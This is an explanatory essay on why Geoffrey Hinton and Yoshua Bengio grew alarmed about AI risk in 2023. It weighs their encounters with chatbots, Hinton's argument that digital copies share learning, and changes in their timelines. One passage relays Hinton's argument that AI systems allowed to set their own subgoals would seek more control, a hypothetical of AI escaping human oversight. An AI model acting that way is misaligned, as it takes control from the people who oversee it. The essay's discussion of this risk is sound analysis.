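# Why leading AI researchers became worried about AI risk in 2023, and what their encounters with chatbots showed

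## What happened in 2023 and what is in dispute

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern artificial intelligence (AI), began warning publicly that AI might escape human control, possibly soon. Both said that part of the reason was their own experience with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told a similar story about himself that year.

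People still disagree about what Hinton and Bengio gained from using chatbots. Researchers had been publishing measurements of language models for years, and the two men were as well placed as anyone to read them. A specialist who knew those results might seem to have little left to learn from typing questions into a chatbot.

### The three laureates

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep neural networks. ACM (2019), which gives the award, credits Hinton with showing in 1986 what backpropagation, a method that traces a network's errors back through its layers and corrects them, could do. Most neural networks still rely on it. LeCun developed a kind of network that became standard in image recognition. Bengio published a landmark paper on neural language models in 2000, so the technology that alarmed him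 in 2023 is partly based on his own work.

The three knew each other well. LeCun had been a junior researcher in Hinton's laboratory and had worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. By 2023 Hinton was dividing his time between Google and the University of Toronto, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Bengio ran Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

*Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 interview in Communications of the ACM, provides a baseline for the researchers' later views. In it, Bengio said that "it might take a very long time before we reach human-level AI", and LeCun said that the smartest systems of the day had less common sense than a house cat. Hinton's stated worry was the misuse of autonomous weapons.

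### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It consists of layers of simple computing units, and each connection between units has a numerical weight that sets how strongly one influences the other. Nobody writes grammar or facts into it by hand. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A learning algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, reduces the network's loss, the usual measure of how badly it predicts. To write something, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

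A network in this raw state continues documents, which is not the same as answering questions. OpenAI (2022), the company that makes ChatGPT, described how it turned one into a chatbot. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the network on those conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. The company trained a second model to imitate those rankings and used the second model's scores to adjust the chatbot.

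The abilities come mostly from the prediction stage, according to OpenAI's announcement of its later model GPT-4. The work with human trainers did not improve exam results, but it did steer how the model replied. Anyone who chats with such a system therefore sees both abilities that come from predicting text and a manner that the company tuned to what people liked.

### From PaLM to the statement on extinction

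On 4 April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English tests. It solved 58% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, close to the 60% average for children aged nine to twelve. It also gave good explanations of jokes that did not appear on the web, an ability that Hinton later singled out.

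OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. The company said at the launch that the underlying network came from a series that had finished training in early 2022, so it was already most of a year old when most people first talked to something like it. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the 90th percentile of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5. But it stayed below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and got two points out of five on an English literature exam. OpenAI added that in casual conversation the difference between the two models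 "can be subtle" and appears only when a task is complex enough. So when someone says that a chat with GPT-4 changed their mind, a good deal depends on what they asked it.

The first of the year's two famous public letters came eight days later. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The letter asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate all jobs, and whether people should build minds that might outsmart and replace them. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explains that staff at the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote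 the text after consulting Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Bengio signed the letter. LeCun did not because he disagreed with its premise, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. Hinton did not sign either because, as he told Metz in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job.

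News broke on 1 May 2023 that Hinton, then 75, had quit. He said he was leaving so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he did not support the pause. According to *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023), he called it "utterly unrealistic" and wanted development to continue with comparable resources going into safety. In the same remarks he called AI an existential risk close enough to demand hard work at once.

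The second letter, released on 30 May, was a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories on the Center for AI Safety's page for the *Statement on AI Risk*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI had not signed the March letter, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed the May statement by the day of its release, but LeCun had not. Around the same time, LeCun tweeted that AI researchers' usual reaction to such prophecies of doom was "face palming", as Mobile World Live reported.

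Signatures are weak evidence of what anyone believed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories of the March pause letter, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Hardly any had signed with real hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean sharing its view of the risk.

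The May statement is more pointed because extinction is the only possible effect of AI it mentions, but it gives no probability or date. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that its brevity was meant to unite people who disagree about the specific risks and remedies. People could sign it in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred over the next century or expected extinction within ten years.

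Neither Hinton nor Bengio has since taken it back. In October 2025, both signed another statement against developing machines more capable than people (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025).

### What "became worried" can mean

The phrase runs together at least three changes, and a person can undergo any of them without the others.

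One is a shorter timeline, meaning an earlier estimate of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks. In March 2023, before he left Google, Hinton said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take "20 years or less" (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*).

Another is a higher conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that such AI is built. A timeline does not by itself determine this probability. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July that many top researchers, "including us three" (Hinton, LeCun and himself), had revised their estimates of when machines would reach human-level competence. If Bengio was right about LeCun, LeCun's timeline had changed too, but LeCun still rejected the conditional risk, telling MIT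 Technology Review that he "completely" disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate humans simply because they were smarter.

Timeline and conditional risk combine by multiplication. Roughly,

P(catastrophe from AI built by year T) = P(such AI is built by T) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built by T).

A hypothetical person who sees a 20% chance of human-level AI within twenty years, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, puts the overall risk at 2%. If a conversation with a chatbot raises the 20% to 60%, the overall risk becomes 6%. This person will sound three times as worried, though their opinion of how dangerous such AI would be hasn't changed. Raising the chance of catastrophe if the AI arrives from 10% to 30%, with the timeline unchanged, would also give 6%. The two estimates are not quite independent, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare, and a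 person might reasonably raise the second because of the first.

The last kind of change is in feeling, or in readiness to act. People can hold a belief for years before it moves them, and they can start acting on an old belief because doing so has become easier or more useful. Bengio's signature on the pause letter was a change in action, but he attributed it to a change in his beliefs about the speed of progress. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" and cited an "unexpected acceleration" in AI. Hinton, by contrast, kept his name off the letter even though he was alarmed in March.

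### The competing explanations

Perhaps the encounters gave Hinton and Bengio new information. Published tests mostly report averages over questions other people chose, so a researcher who asks a model his own question may learn something the averages don't show. If the encounters were informative in this way, the answers must have been surprising even to someone who knew the published record. They must also have been more likely if dangerous AI is near than if it is far off.

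The encounters may instead have made known trends feel concrete. On this view, the chatbots added nothing to the published facts, but a fluent reply affected people more than a table of scores had. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said something similar about the general public. In AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms over surging industry* (2023), she said that earlier AI had been "largely invisible", whereas chatbots had "a really visceral effect". This may not hold for people who build neural networks for a living. If it does, that wouldn't make their worry mistaken, because they might have been too calm about the numbers before.

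The encounters may have given a false impression. Training rewards these programs for plausible text, and human raters then reward them for agreeable answers, so they might easily seem to understand more than they do. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* described a recent precedent, in which the Google researcher Blake Lemoine took the company's chatbot LaMDA for sentient after it gave the answers his leading questions suggested. Some experts also thought the alarm of 2023 was out of touch with the technology. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer, the network design behind all the models named here, told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that the fearmongering was "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do.

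More than one of these explanations could be true. A researcher could learn something real from a model's answer, react to it more strongly than the facts warranted, and also misjudge what produced it. The right explanation may also differ between Hinton and Bengio, or between beliefs about when highly capable AI will arrive and beliefs about how dangerous it would be if it did. A good answer from a chatbot is fairly direct evidence of how capable machines are, but much less direct evidence of whether capable machines would act against people.

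The encounters may also have mattered less than the researchers remember. Other events in the winter and spring of 2023 could have changed their minds. People could read GPT-4's exam results without ever having used it. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and drew Google into a race, which Hinton thought might be "impossible to stop", according to AI Business. Hinton had also been comparing digital and biological intelligence in general terms. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton gave his changed view of that comparison, along with his age, as a reason for leaving Google.

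Other causes could have changed what people said without changing what they believed. Retirement is an obvious one. Margaret Mitchell, who once led Google's AI ethics team, complained to O'Brien that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there. People also find it easier to voice an alarming opinion once respected colleagues have done so. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in AI had such concerns in private, and he called the May statement a "coming-out" for some of them. Those people may only have become more willing to voice their concerns in 2023.

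## Geoffrey Hinton's explanations of his change of mind

Hinton has explained his change of mind in about a dozen interviews and talks since the spring of 2023, and he has not always given the same reason. Several of his reasons are firsthand encounters, such as a Google model explaining a joke and GPT-4 solving a puzzle he had set it. Another is an argument about computer hardware that he could have worked out without using a chatbot. If the hardware argument changed his mind, he may have learned little from the encounters.

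### His views before 2023

For most of his career, Hinton thought machines smarter than people were too far off to worry about. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile (Rothman, 2023), reports that he thought his project might take a century to succeed. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its murderous computer was a neural network, because this made the technology look promising.

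After Hinton abandoned his more recent estimate of when general-purpose AI would arrive, he gave two slightly different accounts of what it had been. In March 2023 he told CBS that he had thought such AI was 20 to 50 years away. Asked whether five years was a silly estimate, he said he wouldn't completely rule it out, according to *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, a post on the forum LessWrong. About five weeks later he told the New York Times that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, as reported in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*.

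Hinton had never doubted that neural networks could learn language. In the 1980s he and his colleagues trained a tiny language model on 112 examples. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which he said that language systems worked much better when people built in no knowledge of language and let the network learn it. He had also sometimes expected too much of the technology. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be much better than doctors at reading medical images by 2021, and later admitted he was wrong.

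Hinton had believed that brains were better than computers. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator, he told Lazarus (2023) that he had held this view for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks. He had planned to improve computers by making them more like brains. He also said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat".

### The joke, the puzzle and the pun

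Lazarus met Hinton on 1 May 2023, minutes after the New York Times reported his departure from Google, and asked what had changed. Hinton answered that PaLM "could explain why a joke was funny. That shocked me." He had concluded that PaLM's kind of intelligence might be much better than ours, in which case it would replace us. A program could explain jokes well without being better than a brain, so Hinton must have had some further reason for this conclusion.

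In later interviews he described explaining a joke as a test he had long had in mind. He told the podcast host Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that PaLM's explanation was the closest he had come to a eureka moment, and that he had "always thought of that as a kind of landmark", according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). In 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that this "had always been a criterion for me" of whether chatbots really understand, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*.

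The word "always" matters because it bears on whether Hinton picked the test before any model could pass it. If he did, PaLM's success resembled a confirmed prediction, and he was right to take it seriously. If he picked it afterwards, he may simply have been impressed by an answer and then decided that such answers counted. Both statements come at least three years after Google published PaLM's joke explanations in April 2022. When he spoke to Lazarus in 2023, he mentioned the shock but not a test. A lecture or interview from before April 2022 in which he named the test would settle the question. Even then, the value of the result would depend on how Google's researchers obtained the explanations.

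The other encounters involved OpenAI's models. Two days after meeting Lazarus, Hinton spoke at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a machine transcript of the talk, includes a puzzle he had recently given GPT-4. In the puzzle, some rooms in his house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. Hinton asked what he should do if he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that he should paint the blue rooms yellow.

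Most people would just paint them white. But GPT-4's answer works, and reaching it requires understanding what fading means and keeping track of time. Hinton said he hadn't expected GPT-4 to manage it. He still wasn't very impressed by its reasoning overall, which he put at "an IQ of like 80 or 90".

Rothman tells a different story, in which Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. Someone at Fox News had emailed Hinton to ask for an interview about AI, and Hinton, who likes sending rude one-line replies, wrote "Fox News is an oxy moron." He then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. Its first answer was that he was calling Fox News fake news. After he pointed out the space before "moron", its next answer added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Rothman writes that Hinton was astonished and that this level of understanding seemed to represent a new era.

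The pun is weaker evidence than it looks. ChatGPT missed half of it until Hinton gave a hint, although plenty of people would have missed it too. The description of astonishment is Rothman's, not Hinton's. The email from Fox News may well have arrived after Hinton had become famous for his warnings. If so, the exchange with ChatGPT can't have started his worry.

Hinton also told Bartlett that, before GPT-4 could search the web, he had asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that the two work on very different scales of time and energy but that both are chain reactions. A compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as it produces more of them.

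He took this as a sign that GPT-4 had found the analogy during training. He reasoned that a network with far fewer connections than a brain has to compress what it knows, and that the most compact way to do so is to store the idea of a chain reaction once and then record how each example differs. This theory is plausible, but the answer doesn't confirm it. GPT-4 could have given the same answer if it had put the analogy together only when asked, or if its training text already contained the comparison. Hinton already held the theory, which made the answer seem more significant to him than it would to someone who didn't.

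### The argument about copies

Hinton gave his fullest account of the hardware argument in May 2024 at AI for Good, a United Nations conference. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he says he became scared while working on analog computers. He wanted to run large language models on 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts.

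Digital computers use a lot of power to ensure that every machine handles the same numbers in exactly the same way. Analog computers save power by letting the physical properties of their parts do the calculating. But no two sets of parts behave quite alike, so connection strengths that work in one machine won't work properly in another. Brains have the same problem. Hinton told Bartlett that if he could see all the connection strengths in Bartlett's brain, they would be of no use to him, because his neurons work slightly differently and have different connections.

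A digital network has no such problem, and this allows it to learn in a way that brains can't:

1. Engineers make many copies of the network, all with identical weights, and run them on separate machines.
2. Each copy reads a different part of the data and calculates how it would change each weight in order to predict that part better.
3. The copies send these proposed changes to one another and take the average.
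4. Every copy makes the averaged change. The copies are now identical again, and each has benefited from data that only the others read.

Suppose a certain weight is 2.4 in two copies of a model. One copy's data would raise it by 0.1 and the other's by 0.3, so both copies raise it by the average, 0.2, to 2.6. They update every other weight the same way at the same time. Hinton told the BBC it was "as if you had 10,000 people" and whatever one of them learned, the rest automatically knew (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*).

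People have to share knowledge by talking. In Hinton's simplified picture, a speaker produces a sentence, and the listener's brain works out how to change its connections so that the listener might have said the same thing. He estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people exchange 10 bits per second at best, whereas copies of a digital model can exchange trillions.

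The numbers are certainly dramatic. If a network has a trillion weights and stores each one as a 16-bit number, a full set of changes takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Bengio has cited a figure of 39 bits per second for speech. At that rate, passing on the changes would take

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 13,000 years.

At Hinton's lower figure of 10 bits per second, the transfer would take about 50,000 years. Machines exchanging a trillion bits per second would need 16 seconds.

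But weight changes can take up far more bits than the new information they contain. Suppose one copy has just read a million tokens. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each one carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, so the whole text carries at most 17 million bits. The copy calculates its weight changes from that text and the old weights, which every other copy already has, so the changes can't contain more new information than the text did. Seventeen million bits is about a millionth of 1.6 × 10^13. At 39 bits per second, a person could communicate that much in about five days.

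The copies could even send each other the text instead. By sending weight changes they save one another the work of learning from it, and I think this is the version of the argument that survives. -

Copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then merge what they have learned. Ten thousand people who each study a different textbook cannot do this, because a person can hand over a textbook in a second but the recipient still has to study it. The gain from using 10,000 copies is smaller than a factor of 10,000, since different parts of the data often teach the same thing.

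This argument depends on how digital computers work, and Hinton had been running neural networks on them for decades. A researcher who had never used ChatGPT could have thought of it. When Hinton told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson what had made him "really nervous" in early 2023, he mentioned only the idea that digital intelligence might be better than analog intelligence, according to The Singju Post (2026).

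### What the language models added

Still, the copying argument isn't enough by itself to show that machines will overtake people, because copies of a network that learns badly will share bad lessons. Hinton also needed evidence that these networks learn something worth sharing, and he got that from language models.

At EmTech he said that the performance of systems like GPT-4 was one of the things that had changed his mind about brains and computers. He estimated that such models have about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a brain, yet hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. On those figures, a model holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain does. Hinton inferred that backpropagation might be a much better learning method than whatever the brain uses.

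That figure shouldn't carry much weight. It counts the kind of knowledge people write down, but a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and recognize faces. A model's breadth also partly reflects being trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. And GPT-4's exam results were public, so people could learn that it had broad knowledge without talking to it.

Hinton's reasoning in 2023 was partly about trends. He told the New York Times to compare AI at the time with AI five years earlier and project the difference forward, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forum post that quotes the interview. He also told the BBC that GPT-4 could already do simple reasoning and that, given the rate of progress, it would get better quite fast.

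PaLM's explanation of a joke persuaded Hinton that a model really understood what it had read, which the trends and the hardware argument could not do. It therefore also persuaded him that the copies had understanding to share. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports that, at a University of Toronto event with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in 2023, he named PaLM's explanation and the speed at which networks share information as the things that convinced him. He also said that AI was still terrible at telling jokes.

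### From smarter machines to dangerous ones

Hinton's reasons for thinking that smarter machines would be dangerous have very little to do with chatbots. He argues that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals because this makes them more useful. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so the systems will tend to seek it. He compares them to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon to make its mother pick it up. He also told Lazarus that the only case he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and that evolution had wired the mother to care.

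Some people made these arguments long before 2023. In an interview recorded when he received the Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton said that Alan Turing had implied them in the early 1950s. Hinton wished he had worried sooner, but said that most people "don't think about that problem until it gets close" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024).

This suggests that the events of 2023 mainly changed his timeline. When Nicholas Thompson interviewed him at AI for Good and asked why he had felt such fear, Hinton said he had realized that machines would become more intelligent than people "sooner than I thought". He also said they were "just a better form of intelligence", which might raise the conditional risk too, since a better intelligence would be harder to control.

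Hinton didn't calculate his probabilities of catastrophe. He told Lazarus that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give each 50%. By 2025 he often said there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe people out, but he called this "just gut", so the lower number doesn't show that he had found reassuring evidence in between.

Hinton's feelings also don't simply follow his beliefs. He told Lazarus in 2023 that he had been unable to sleep for months. Two years later he told Bartlett that he could see the threat intellectually but had not come to terms with it emotionally, especially what it could mean for his children.

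### Roger Grosse and the decision to speak

Other people helped persuade Hinton to go public. He said at AI for Good that he became acutely aware of the threat at the beginning of 2023 and began talking around March to others who were scared. He named one of them, Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. They encouraged him to speak out, and he then decided to leave Google.

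He had told part of this story at EmTech a year earlier, when he credited a professor he thought highly of but did not name. The professor, probably Grosse, had told him that people were blind to the danger and would listen to him.

By Hinton's account, he was already frightened when his conversations with Grosse and the others began, so they affected what he said in public but not what he believed. The conversations may also have made him surer of his fears, as talking to people who agree with you often does. His resignation is a poor measure of how alarmed he was. He told Bartlett that he left mainly because of his age, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety.

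### Comparing the accounts

TIME (2023) gives the most precise date for the change. It describes a "slow eureka moment" during February 2023, when Hinton realized that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and just not "scaled up quite as big". The table lists this account with his other explanations.

| Date | Occasion | Reason Hinton gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | New York Times interview, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* | Five years of progress, projected forward |
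| 1 May 2023 | Spectator interview, Lazarus | PaLM's joke explanation; he also described how digital systems share learning |
| 2 May 2023 | BBC interview, Taylor | GPT-4's knowledge, the rate of progress, copies that share learning |
| 3 May 2023 | EmTech talk, Coconote | GPT-4's performance, a better learning method, copies that share learning |
| 2023 | Toronto event, Information Age | PaLM's joke explanation and fast sharing |
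| October 2023 | Magazine profile, TIME | Digital intelligence may already be better than the brain |
| November 2023 | New Yorker profile, Rothman | Growing unease while using ChatGPT (Rothman's narration) |
| May 2024 | AI for Good, Digital Watch | Work on analog computers, which led to the copying argument |
| June 2025 | Bartlett interview, The Singju Post | ChatGPT and earlier Google chatbots, PaLM's joke explanation, copies that share learning |
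| February 2026 | Tyson interview, The Singju Post | Digital intelligence may be better than analog |
| 2026 | Kantrowitz interview, CEOInterviews | "A combination of two things", the first being chatbots that explained jokes |

The second of the two things Hinton mentioned to Kantrowitz was presumably the copying argument. He made it two minutes later in the same recording, and CEOInterviews quotes it in *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

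Hinton's explanations in the table differ, but he mentioned both the joke and the sharing of knowledge on the first day, so he didn't invent either later to justify his alarm. Interviewers asked him different questions, and journalists chose which parts of his answers to report. The joke may appear so often in the press because it makes a better anecdote than averaged weight changes.

The dates are harder to reconcile. Hinton told the New York Times that his worry had begun in 2022, but at AI for Good he said the realization came at the beginning of 2023. He described it to Bartlett as "a eureka month or two" around the release of ChatGPT. These could all be parts of one gradual change. But GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so unless Hinton had early access, the paint puzzle can't have caused a change of mind in February, though it may have strengthened one. He also gave all these accounts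 after the fact, and people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

His chronology suggests that neither reason was enough on its own. During the decades when he thought brains were better, digital networks could already share what they learned, but this didn't alarm him while they could do very little. PaLM's joke explanations were public by April 2022, when he worked at Google, which made PaLM. He dates his acute fear to most of a year later, when his work on analog computers made him compare the two kinds of intelligence directly.

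## The accounts of Yoshua Bengio, Douglas Hofstadter and language researchers

Hinton's story is scattered across interviews, but Bengio wrote his down in an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He posted it in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. In it, he recounts his change of mind in chronological order and admits that he began by trying to expose the chatbot's mistakes.

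### From Stuart Russell's book to GPT-4

In 2019 Bengio read an advance copy of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of very capable machines whose behavior doesn't match human intentions. Bengio writes that he understood the argument "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for him and his career, and he went on working as before.

He could do that because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. The programs in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He assumed society would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it faced its dangers. The AI of the far future would probably also work quite differently, so it seemed hard to design safety measures for it yet.

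When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for failures and found cases in which its answers were incoherent. These fit his theory that neural networks lacked what psychologists call system 2, the slow, deliberate reasoning they distinguish from fast, intuitive thinking. He had spent almost a decade trying to build system 2 into neural networks, and he took the failures as a sign that ChatGPT was still a long way from it.

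Within a month or two, Bengio was increasingly impressed anyway. He decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and that ChatGPT could usually produce at least "the appearance of reasoning". GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning. OpenAI had not published the design, but Bengio's educated guess was that it had probably changed nothing fundamental and had just used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. But he and other researchers had argued in several papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients these networks didn't have. If a larger network of the same kind was starting to reason, less might be missing than he had supposed.

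Bengio's estimate for human-level AI moved to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". Counted from August 2023, that means a 90% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2043.

Bengio's account is more persuasive than Hinton's story about the joke because Bengio was looking for failures. He expected ChatGPT to fall short, found evidence that it did, and still changed his mind. But the essay doesn't quote any questions or answers, so readers can't check what impressed him, as they can with GPT-4's reply to Hinton's paint puzzle.

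### His research, his reading and his grandchild

The early arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 can't explain the whole change in Bengio's timeline. He told The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 that most AI researchers had expected systems that competent in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. If nothing but the chatbots' arrival date had changed, he should have put human-level AI 30 to 40 years away, the gap between those two estimates. Instead he put it at 5 to 20. These are rough figures given in conversation, but they suggest he had also come to think that getting from such chatbots to human-level AI would take much less time.

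It is unclear what Bengio's old estimate was. He told the Senate in July 2023 that it had been somewhere between a few decades and a century, but the essay a few weeks later gave it as "decades to centuries". In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from that autumn, Lovely described it as 20 to 100 years, and Bengio agreed. His new estimate hardly varies between accounts.

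GPT-4's better reasoning and Bengio's own research both gave him reason to think human-level AI was closer than he had thought. For more than two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that he thought might supply the missing system 2 abilities. In his Senate testimony, Bengio said that Hinton thought researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients, while he and LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. But his own work led him to believe that the field "could be close to a breakthrough" on them.

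Outsiders can't easily weigh this private evidence from Bengio's laboratory, and scientists are often too hopeful about their own projects. The evidence also can't explain the timing of his worry by itself, because he had been doing the work since before ChatGPT existed. Presumably the chatbots made it matter more, because if they had already solved the intuitive half of thinking, only the other half might be left to solve.

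Bengio's views on the danger came mostly from reading and argument. Russell's book had persuaded him that building AI that does what people want is harder than it sounds. He told Lovely that when his timeline changed, the conclusion was "one plus one equals two", since nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe and it might come in five years. In terms of the formula given earlier, he had accepted a substantial conditional risk since 2019, but he thought the AI that posed it was far off until the chatbots changed his estimate.

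He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Later he also worried that even if someone found a safe method, criminals might ignore it, and so might the few people who want machines that are smarter than us and independent of us. He had also noticed AutoGPT, a free program released in spring 2023 that turned a chatbot into an agent that set its own subgoals and acted on the internet. AutoGPT wasn't very capable, but it showed how easily someone could do this.

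Bengio credits part of his argument to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023, which made the point that human-level AI would soon become superhuman because digital machines can share what they learn. This is slightly at odds with TIME's profile of Bengio from that September, in which he says that he and Hinton reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". The two statements can both be true, since Bengio signed the pause letter in March, before the talk. But even if the two men had never spoken, they were reacting to some of the same programs in the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be.

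Bengio's grandson was 20 months old when Bengio wrote the essay, and Bengio says the boy was very present in his thoughts. The boy would be about 21 at the far end of Bengio's new estimate. Having a grandchild gave Bengio no evidence about AI, but it made the dates matter more to him.

### A comfortable belief

Bengio had heard the arguments for years without acting on them. David Krueger, one of his master's students, had worried about AI risk for a decade, but Bengio told Lovely that he hadn't paid much attention. He said that, like many people, he "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable".

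Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to be less critical of arguments for conclusions one wants to be true. Bengio had built his career on the idea that his work did good. In the essay he describes how painful it is to consider that this work might do great harm, and how readily people look for reassurance instead. He gave the radio program a similar explanation of why so few researchers had foreseen the danger.

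If Bengio is right about himself, an encounter with a chatbot could have affected him greatly without giving him much information about danger. His belief that human-level AI was far away had let him accept Russell's argument yet ignore it, and ChatGPT made that belief hard to keep. His concern would then have jumped because that belief was no longer suppressing it, and the jump would have corrected an old mistake.

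This explanation fits almost anyone, which weakens it. LeCun worked for a company that builds AI, which gave him a motive to think it safe. Bengio now has a motive to think AI dangerous, because since 2023 he has become one of the best-known voices on AI risk and has founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. People who change their minds also tend to see their old view as wishful thinking. Bengio concedes in the essay that biases probably still affect his judgment. Krueger's case supports his explanation best, because it shows that the arguments were available in Bengio's own research group long before the evidence changed, and that he set them aside without refuting them.

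### How the story had changed by 2026

Bengio's later accounts are simpler and leave out the search for failures and the work on system 2. He told the podcast Silicon Valley Girl (2026) that he became concerned when he realized that machines could handle language as well as people do, which Alan Turing had regarded in 1950 as the threshold to machines that could overtake us. He had mentioned Turing in 2023 too, but as one observation among several. Hampson's profile in *Yoshua Bengio*, also from 2026, attributes his change of mind entirely to ChatGPT and dates it to the end of 2022.

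Bengio's emphasis on language is odd, because in October 2025 he said in the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* that the leading systems could understand 200 languages but were far worse than average people at reasoning and planning. If so, machines had gone almost three years after mastering language without reaching human level in other respects, and Turing's threshold was a poor guide to their other abilities. The 2023 essay separates language from reasoning, and Bengio wrote it much closer to the events, so it is probably the better record of why he became worried.

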